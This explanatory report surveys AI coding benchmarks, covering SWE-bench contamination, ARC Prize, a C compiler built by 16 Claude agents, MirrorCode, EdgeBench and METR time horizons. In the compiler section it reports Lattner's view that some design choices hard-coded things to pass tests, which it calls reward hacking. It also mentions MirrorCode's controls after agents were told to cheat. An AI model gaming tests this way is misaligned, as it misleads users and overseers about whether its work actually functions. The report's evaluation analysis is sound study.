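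OpenAI's count of faulty tasks, 59.4% of 138, comes to 82 of the 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%. Mythos 5 failed about 22 tasks, so it must have passed around 60 of the faulty ones. Some of those may have been good guesses, since a programmer who knows a project can often predict how it names things. Others plausibly came from memory of the published repairs. The last ten points or so are therefore poor evidence of better programming. Most of the rise since 2024 happened below 84%, but contamination may have contributed there too, and OpenAI did not estimate by how much.

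### The successor, SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Researchers at the data company Scale AI had introduced it the previous September, with 1,865 longer tasks divided into public, held-out and commercial groups. The held-out tasks stay secret, and the commercial ones come from companies' own code (Sawers, *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate*, 2026). When OpenAI asked models the same memory questions about this test, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

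The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In June 2026, R&D World reported scores of 80.3% for Mythos 5 and 80.0% for Fable 5, while The Decoder reported 80.3% for Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Anthropic's November comparison table for Fable 5.2 no longer includes SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were faulty. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 faulty tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. As before, some tests required details that the instructions left out. Others passed incomplete work, which the engineers considered the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. An 80% pass rate could therefore overstate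 or understate what a model can do.

Neither test shows whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. Scores also rose sharply on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks that models had memorised less. The difference between 23% and 80% is too large for the known faults to explain, but a difference of a few points between two leading models means very little.

### How much could be contamination or training for the test?

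*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) concludes that models often improve at a particular test rather than at the skill it is supposed to measure. The paper collects the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published on 52 benchmarks. On 27 of them, at least one model had reached 80%. Of the other 25, fifteen dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Models tended to master a test within a year or two and then score much lower on its replacement.

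A low score on a new test is weak evidence that earlier gains came from memorised answers, because researchers design new tests to be hard for current models. If the gains came only from memorisation, scores on replacement tests should stay low until the new answers leaked. Deveci and Ataman found that a model that improves on one test usually improves on others of the same type. Still, published scores alone cannot show how much of a rise comes from memorisation, so tasks that the models could not have seen provide better evidence.

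Secret tasks are the most direct way to guard against memorised answers, but they can leak if a tester sends them to a model on its developer's servers, as anyone testing GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 has to do. The annual ARC Prize competition avoids this by running every entry offline on hidden puzzles, so entrants could not have memorised the answers or looked them up. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reported that the winning score came from the hidden part of the test. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, the best offline entry scored 72.56%.

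They could still prepare for the type of puzzle. A model with 76 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models, scored 35.69% on the competition's public ranking for ARC-AGI-2 after training from scratch, so a narrow specialist can evidently solve about a third of these puzzles. The surrounding software matters too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several agents write and test small programs that transform the grids, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public ranking, which Frieder attributed to many complementary design and training choices. Success on the hidden puzzles shows that the whole system can solve problems it has not seen, but not how much the language model contributed.

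Newly written tasks have a similar advantage while they are new. One example is DeepSeek-R1's large lead over DeepSeek-V3 on contest problems from after the training cutoff. ARC-AGI-3 is a more demanding example, because its whole format was unfamiliar when the leading models scored below 1%. Developers have been able to practise on the public games since March, so training for the format may well have contributed to the later scores. But the scored games were different, and Astra had to discover their rules during play.

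Training aimed at tests is harder to rule out than memorization, and it isn't always a problem. If a developer trains a model on thousands of software faults and it gets better at repairing faults in general, customers benefit. The higher scores are misleading only if the skill doesn't carry over to other work. One check is whether a model improves on many different tests. Anthropic's November table lists higher scores for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1 on every test with results for both. These include two newer coding tests, FrontierCode 2.0 (up from 32.4% to 49.1%) and FrontierSWE v2 (up from 56.3% to 69.9%), and the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Anthropic chose which tests to list, so this evidence is useful but incomplete.

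The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because a model cannot memorise a proof that nobody has written. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which dates from 2002. As Aaronson (2026) explained in *The Mathocalypse*, the conjecture implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the problem exactly. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. This means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent, a number derived from a square table of numbers, grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both results come with versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line. Also in November, the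 mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and describes how closely the prime numbers follow a regular pattern. Proofs, like computer programs, are unusually easy to check, but these results rule out the possibility that the models have improved only by remembering answers.

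## What did building a C compiler show about long coding projects?

Most coding benchmarks consist of separate tasks, each confined to one bug or feature. But the parts of a large program depend on one another, so a poor decision on the first day can cause failures two weeks later. In the best-known test of whether models can manage such a project, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in early 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set up the experiment and described it the day Anthropic released the model.

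### What a compiler does

A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. Suppose the shop's page counter contained this line of C:

`pages = (results + 9) / 10;`

Dividing whole numbers in C drops the remainder, so 20 results give two pages and 21 give three. The processor has no single instruction for the whole line, so the compiler translates it into several instructions that copy the number of results from memory into a register (a small, fast storage slot inside the processor), add nine, divide by ten, and copy the answer back to memory. Different types of processor use different instructions, so a compiler that supports three types needs three versions of this translation step.

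*CCC vs GCC* (2026), an independent test of Claude's compiler, explains that turning C code into a program takes four stages. A preprocessor inserts shared definitions into each file. The compiler itself translates the result into assembly language, a readable form of the processor's instructions. An assembler converts that into the numbers the processor reads, and a linker joins the files into one program. People often use "compiler" to mean all four together.

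Most software can tolerate a few bugs, but a bug in a compiler can silently produce wrong programs for everyone who uses it. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is especially hard to compile. It has millions of lines of code, some in assembly language, and relies on special features of GCC, the standard open-source compiler, in development since 1987. A basic version of the kernel for ordinary PCs includes 2,844 C files. If the compiler produces a wrong instruction for one of them, it can stop the computer from starting, often with no sign of which file caused the failure.

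### How the agents worked

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Carlini asked for a compiler that could build Linux and replace GCC. It had to be written in Rust and use only Rust's standard library. He specified a few points of the design, such as an intermediate form of the code that the compiler could improve repeatedly, and left the rest to the agents. They had no internet access.

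The harness was a short script that started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a fixed prompt and restarted it whenever it finished. The prompt told the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Each session began in a new container (an isolated environment on the computer) with no memory of earlier sessions, so the prompt also told the agents to keep detailed progress notes for later sessions. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by shutting down the program running it.

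No agent was in charge of the others. An agent claimed a job by writing a text file, called a lock, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same job, the version-control system rejected the second claim, and that agent had to choose another job. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the lock. Carlini also gave some agents fixed roles. One removed duplicate code, others worked on speed or documentation, and another criticised the design as an experienced Rust programmer might.

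Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would work to pass whatever tests he gave them, even if those tests led them to solve the wrong problem. He collected existing test suites for compilers, watched for mistakes and added tests that caught them. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting code that did this. He also adapted the tests to the models' weaknesses. The tests printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the model's working memory with useless text, and had a fast option that ran 1% or 10% of the cases, because Claude would otherwise spend hours on testing.

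The agents could easily work in parallel while many separate tests were failing, because each could take a different one. After they had passed 99% of the test suite, each worked on compiling a different small open-source program. They could no longer divide the work this way when they tried to compile Linux, because it was one enormous task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

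Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files Claude's compiler had handled were fine. If it didn't, the test could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again. Halving the suspects each time would find one faulty file among 100 in about seven builds. Each agent received different files, so the agents found different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding these took a further search.

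The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, or about 1,400 for each of the finished compiler's 100,000 lines. A line of code usually takes perhaps a dozen tokens, so nearly all of the output was reasoning, commands, notes and code that the agents later replaced.

### What the compiler could and could not do

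Carlini reported that the compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for x86 (used in most PCs), ARM (used in most phones) and RISC-V (a newer open design) processors. It also compiled the database programs SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test", a collection of difficult cases.

Claude's compiler still depended on GCC in places. An x86 processor starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs in that mode. The compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it used GCC for this part. Its own assembler and linker were unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration. Even with every optimisation turned on, it produced slower programs than GCC did with every optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to get the agents to fix several of these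 problems but mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking features that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

Outside testers confirmed much of this but found further faults. *CCC vs GCC*, published three days after Carlini's post, reports that the compiler compiled all 2,844 C files of an x86 version of Linux without error. The linker then failed with about 40,000 error messages, because the compiler had written faulty entries into two tables that the kernel needs. The agents were still changing the code after Carlini's post, so the version tested here may have differed from his. Within hours of the release, users found that the example program in the project's instructions, which prints a greeting, did not compile on a fresh installation of two common versions of Linux. The compiler looked in the wrong place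 for two standard files.

The speed tests gave very different results depending on the program:

- Gnanasekaran, in *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, used a simulator of a simple theoretical computer. Claude's version gave correct results and ran 12% faster than unoptimised GCC code, but 2.76 times slower than optimised code.
- Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, used eight programs from a standard industry test. Performance fell by more than 70% on average compared with GCC. One of the eight crashed consistently on an ARM processor.
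- *CCC vs GCC* ran 42 database operations in SQLite. The results were correct, but they took 2 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 10.3 seconds for unoptimised GCC code.

In the last result, SQLite ran 737 times slower when built with the new compiler than with GCC. A single query accounted for about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown would have been roughly twelvefold. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slowdown to poor use of registers, which makes the program constantly copy values to and from memory, and argues that the delay compounds over a billion repetitions. But if each operation takes ten times as long, a billion of them also take ten times as long in total. The GCC version also answered the query in 0.047 seconds, too short for a billion steps on any ordinary processor. More probably, a hidden fault in the compiler made SQLite use a far slower method to reach the same answer.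 If so, a test that checked only the answer would have missed the fault.

Chips and Cheese found another fault of this kind. Claude's compiler accepted a program that mixed incompatible data types, while GCC correctly rejected it. A test suite containing only valid programs cannot show whether a compiler rejects invalid ones.

### An expert's review of the code

Chris Lattner, who built Clang, a major alternative to GCC, read the compiler's code and history. In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), he called the compiler real progress and a milestone for the industry, though not a revolution. Earlier AI tools could write single functions, but these agents had kept a consistent structure across a whole system. He compared the result to what "a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project".

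He was more critical of how the code would cope with new programs. Several design choices seemed intended to pass the tests rather than to handle C in general, and the bugs users reported seemed to confirm this. Ben's Bites' *Claude's C Compiler shows AI elevates the role of human judgment*, a short summary of the review, gives the example of hard-coding things to make tests pass. That would be reward hacking, like the special rule for exactly 20 results in the page counter.

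Lattner saw nothing new in the compiler's design, which closely follows GCC and LLVM, the open-source project that includes Clang, even in the names of some operations. He argued that models at the time were good at assembling known techniques when success was easy to measure, but that inventing a new technique is different because no test suite exists for it yet. He was judging a February 2026 model on a task with a well-known solution, so his assessment does not show that later models cannot produce new ideas. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 are strong evidence that they can, at least where a computer can check the result.

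### Did the models improve, or the set-up?

Carlini reports that he used the compiler project to test models throughout the Claude 4 series. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, produced one that compiled Linux.

However, Carlini does not say that every model had the same harness. He describes teams of parallel agents as a new approach and credits rapid progress in both models and the software around them. In particular, he created the GCC reference after the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, so Opus 4.5 may never have had that help. Rerunning Opus 4.5 with the final harness and the same budget would show how much of the difference came from the model.

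The improvement from the early Opus 4 models to Opus 4.5 is easier to attribute to the models, because passing ordinary compiler tests did not require the GCC method. It also matches at least one outside programmer's experience. Willison (2026) writes in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Opus 4.5 was the first model to produce generally correct results for him in Claude Code. Before that, he had to correct the agent so often that it did not clearly save time. He considers the arrival of Claude Fable 5 and similar models in June and July 2026 a second turning point.

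### Copied code and human help

Many critics objected that the models had already seen programs like this in training. C compilers are among the best-documented programs, and Lattner thinks the code of GCC and LLVM was clearly in Claude's training data. Claude had no internet access during the experiment, but it could still use what it had learned from that data. Some observers found that parts of the result, including standard header files, strongly resembled existing code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that Opus 4.6 could build an equally large program of an unfamiliar kind.

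It is harder to explain the difference between models by their training on existing compilers. GCC and LLVM are decades old and public, so earlier Claude models had almost certainly trained on them too, yet they could not build a compiler that handled large projects. Opus 4.6 may have remembered more of the code, but it also had to translate the design into Rust, make the parts work together and find the bugs. Lattner rejected the complaint that Claude had learned from earlier work, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built Clang.

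A stronger objection is that the agents had human help. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way forward when all 16 agents were stuck. The agents wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini decided what counted as success and noticed when the process had stopped working. The agents could also check their compiler against GCC, and most new projects have no finished program to compare with. A company that wants software nobody has built before would have to write the tests itself, and would often discover only later what it should have asked for.

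InfoQ also reports a fair correction to the popular comparison between Claude's two weeks and the 37 years of work on GCC. The software executive Steve Sinofsky replied that GCC already worked for the C language of 1987. Programmers spent the following decades adapting it to new processors and new versions of C, and improving its optimisation. Carlini makes a more modest comparison, saying that the $20,000 was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

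### MirrorCode: rebuilding 25 programs

One project by one company cannot show how often agents succeed. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, launched with METR in June 2026, is a broader test. An agent has to reproduce an existing program's behavior without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program, which it can run with any command to see the output.

The 25 programs include small tools such as a calendar, as well as software for cryptography, data compression and biology. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original in hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees an average of 34% of these tests, so it cannot pass by storing the right answers. Epoch AI also moves the finished code to a separate environment without the original program, so the agent cannot secretly use it. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none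 succeeded.

Large budgets are also important. Many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. A single run of one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600, and the agent worked for 19 days without help.

Claude Opus 4.7 came close to completing gotree, a tool for analysing evolutionary trees with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The attempt took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only on an unusual case in a command for editing dates. They don't count as solutions because the official rule requires every test to pass.

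The paper's overall results, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 466*, were:

| Best result by any model | Number of programs |
|---|---|
| Passed every test | 17 |
| Passed more than 99% but not all | 4 |
| Never reached 99% | 4 |

Eight programs were therefore never fully solved. These figures count only the best of many attempts, so they overstate what a user could expect from one run. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports average complete-solution rates of 56% for Opus 4.7, 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Failed attempts usually still passed at least 90% of the tests.

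Two of the programs, pkl and ruff, resemble a compiler because they also have to read and analyse a programming language. Pkl is Apple's language for writing configuration files and has 61,000 lines of code. The paper reports that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented it, but The Decoder reports that no model solved any of the largest tasks. Both can be true if Opus 4.7's version of pkl, like its version of gotree, passed nearly all the tests but not every one. Ruff, which checks and formats Python code, was the hardest of all the programs for the models.

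On MirrorCode, Epoch AI found that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs. Because Epoch AI gives every model the same simple harness, the rise to 56% must come mostly from the models, which Carlini's comparison could not establish. Opus 4.7 cost a third as much to run as Opus 4.1 on the same tasks, while GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

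The models had probably seen the source code of many of these programs during training, since all of it is public. Epoch AI tested what the models remembered and found that they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on some they did remember. Memory may still have helped, but it cannot be the main explanation. A more important limit is that the models could settle every question about what a new program should do by checking the existing one. This removes much of the uncertainty of ordinary software work, as GCC did in Carlini's experiment.

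Meta's ProgramBench, from May 2026, uses the same idea with 200 programs, including FFmpeg, SQLite and the software that runs the PHP programming language. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* reports that four leading agents used 23% to 34% of their actions to experiment with the original program. ProgramBench limits each task to a thousand steps and six hours, less than half the time Opus 4.7 needed for gotree. A failure on one of its larger programs may therefore reflect the time limit as much as the model's ability. Vetto's revised version has 50 tasks and adds controls against duplicate tests, cheating and unfair requirements.

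### EdgeBench: what happens with more time

*EdgeBench* (2026), by the Seed research group at the Chinese company ByteDance, measures how an agent's work improves over many hours, whereas MirrorCode mainly measures whether the agent finishes. EdgeBench has 134 tasks. Of these, 36 involve software engineering, and the rest cover science, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task and reaches 320 hours for the longest. Some of the software tasks require thousands of lines of changes, and the largest more than 100,000.

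The agent can run its own tests as often as it likes. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases and returns feedback. ByteDance ran five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three times on each task for 12 hours. On individual tasks, progress was irregular, with long periods of no improvement and sudden breakthroughs. Averaged over all 134 tasks, it followed a smooth curve:

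S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here S(t) is the best score reached after t hours, S_max is the score's ceiling, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises. If the ceiling is 60 points, t_mid is three hours and β is 1, the agent scores 30 after three hours, 40 after six, 48 after 12 and about 53 after 24. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. Carlini's agents met a similar limit when further work on the compiler broke as much as it fixed, although an average over many tasks can't be used to predict what will happen on one project.

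The curve predicted the second half of the 12-hour runs from the first 6.5 hours with a typical error of less than one point. It also fitted smaller sets of runs lasting 28 and 72 hours. The close fit is partly to be expected, because the researchers recorded the best score so far, which can never fall, and averaged it over many tasks. Several other S-shaped curves fitted almost equally well. The agents kept improving for many hours, so a test that stops after one hour underestimates them.

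ByteDance also compared models released since September 2025 and found that the speed at which agents improve during a run had doubled about every three months. This rapid trend covers less than a year, and the models ran under different conditions. The GPT models used OpenAI's Codex and the others used Claude Code, and Opus 4.8 mostly had a much larger working memory than the rest. ByteDance also measured speed of improvement on tasks it chose because no current agent could reach the maximum score. The tasks' average of 57 hours of expert effort therefore does not mean that the models can complete 57-hour jobs, which is what time horizons measure.

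Agents did better when they continued their earlier work than when they made several independent attempts in the same total time, and a larger working memory helped them retain what they had learned. But Carlini's agents started every session with an empty memory, so they depended on the shared code, the tests and the notes that earlier sessions had left.

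## How fast is the length of coding task that models can finish growing?

The C compiler and the MirrorCode programs show how large a job an agent can finish, but not how quickly that size is growing. METR compares models released years apart by their time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. METR estimates that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. More recent estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to a little over four. The growth is better established than any single model's horizon, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

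### How METR measures a horizon

METR begins with a fixed set of tasks. From January 2026 it used 228, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. Each task is self-contained and a program can score the result, according to METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

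METR then pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, to complete each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of only the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. If one engineer takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid times and used an expert's figure instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical study from the University of California, Berkeley.

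Next, an agent attempts each task six to eight times, because a model may pass on one run and fail on another. METR chooses the harness after trying the model on a smaller set of practice tasks, and limits the time and tokens for each run.

The last step turns more than a thousand passes and failures into one curve. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March research note on its modelling assumptions. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

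odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, h ÷ t is 1 and the probability of success is 50%. Plotted against task length on a logarithmic scale, the probability of success follows a falling S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. A program finds the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so four near-identical tasks count as two.

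### GPT-5 as an example

In August 2025 METR reported horizons for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, the figures quoted by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. These two numbers fix the whole curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4, because the model succeeds four times for every failure. At 25 minutes, h ÷ t is 137 ÷ 25, or 5.48, so β has to satisfy 5.48^β = 4. The solution is the logarithm of 4 divided by the logarithm of 5.48, or about 0.815. Each time a task's length doubles, GPT-5's odds of success fall by a factor of 2^0.815, or about 1.76. The curve then gives a prediction for any length:

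| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5's 50% horizon is little more than two hours, but it should complete about a quarter of day-long tasks and fail about one in 16 five-minute tasks. Extending the same curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

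When a model's predicted success rate is 50%, it may still pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. They calculated that if attempts at the same task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. So after an agent fails twice at a task, a third attempt is less likely to work than the curve alone would suggest.

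The 80% horizon appeals to people who want reliable work, but METR does not measure it separately. METR reads it from a curve with only two adjustable numbers, and results on long, hard tasks help set both. A model that gets better at tasks it rarely solves can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limitations.

### What a horizon does not mean

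A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though it is often taken to mean that a model can work on its own for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and have less to look up. For Claude Opus 4.7's work on gotree, for instance, the figure to compare with a time horizon is the weeks an engineer would have needed, not the 14 hours the model took.

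The contractors METR compares models with are also new to the project. An engineer who maintains the shop's website might repair the page counter in ten minutes, while a freelancer who has never seen the code might need an hour. METR therefore warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could solve them at once. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who has followed the work so far would understand.

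### The results since March 2025

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a horizon of just under an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The published version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, added that the trend might have accelerated since 2024.

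In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Its estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214 for GPT-5 and from 289 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the original GPT-4. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the change reflects the choice of tasks.

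METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It includes tasks much longer than the earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models still fell short of people on work that requires judgement.

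Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(24 ÷ d) in two years:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 11-fold |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 21-fold |
| January 2026 tasks, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 48-fold |
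| January 2026 tasks, models since 2024 | 89 days | 300-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 100-fold |

The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The interval for the 131-day estimate corresponds to between 23-fold and 113-fold growth in two years. The 89-day estimate is the easiest to distort because it covers only two years and a few models.

The growth rate also depends on the starting point. On the January tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 later reached about 12 hours. That is a 140-fold increase in 21 months, but it includes the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that METR added to the results in April 2025, had a horizon of 121 minutes on the same tasks. Opus 4.6, released ten months later, had a horizon about six times as long, which is a doubling about every four months. The intervals for these two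 models do not overlap. Horizons therefore rose substantially even after the first reasoning models.

### How precise is a single horizon?

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who also forecasts AI progress, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR calculates such an interval by repeatedly drawing a random sample of its task families, tasks and attempts, with some left out and others included more than once, and fitting the curve again each time. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on which long tasks are in the sample.

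Opus 4.6 was also close to the limit of what the tasks could measure. Of the 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR can't estimate a 50% horizon accurately without plenty of tasks that the model fails, and few remained. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

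Horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In its March note, METR took the Opus 4.6 data and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

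METR's fitting program also mistakenly penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling. Horizons had doubled six or seven times between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so the correction would lengthen the doubling time by only around 5%.

Contamination is less of a concern than it was on SWE-bench Verified, because only about 15% of the tasks are public. When METR checked by leaving those out, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning problems where the goal is to get the best possible result. Opus 4.5 had failed one of them on every attempt and two others three times out of four, while Opus 4.6 solved the first every time and the others nearly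 always. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 was good at other problems of this type. METR considered the scores legitimate, but a handful of tasks still accounted for nearly five hours of Opus 4.6's original horizon.

### Estimated human times

Long tasks are hard to time because someone has to spend a day or more on each attempt. In the January 2026 set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the other 26. This is probably the most serious weakness in the recent horizons, since those are the tasks that separate the best models.

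In a March note, METR estimated how large the errors in task length might be. It compared the times of different people who had completed the same task, and compared estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. A task with a true length of four hours could therefore easily appear in the data as a 12-hour task.

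Errors of this kind do not simply cancel out. A task is more likely to be among the longest on the list if someone overestimated its length, and these overestimates raise the best models' horizons. To see by how much, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours. Recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated tasks cannot explain the results. A second method was to add artificial noise to the task lengths, measure its effect and extrapolate back to data without noise. This suggested that the leading models' horizons should be about 30% lower, but anything from 0 to 60% was plausible.

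*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis from late November 2026, tested how the same uncertainty affects the trend by varying how the human times entered the calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less stable. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than they should be by the typical difference between two people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be about 5 hours or about 28 hours instead of 12.

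An error that multiplies every task length by the same number doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by that number and leaves the ratios between models the same. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it would move the date on which models reached a given length by about five months.

Other errors make METR's horizons too short. METR uses only the times of people who succeeded, and those who gave up would presumably have needed longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. METR may also have underestimated how fast horizons are growing if it gave the harder tasks to better engineers, because its times for those tasks would then be too short compared with its times for easy ones. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

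### Is each tenfold increase equally hard?

The usual chart shows a rise from 3 minutes to 30 as equal to a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with item response theory, a technique from educational testing that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each student's ability together. They treated tasks as the questions and models as the students to estimate how difficult each task is for AI, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes a person.

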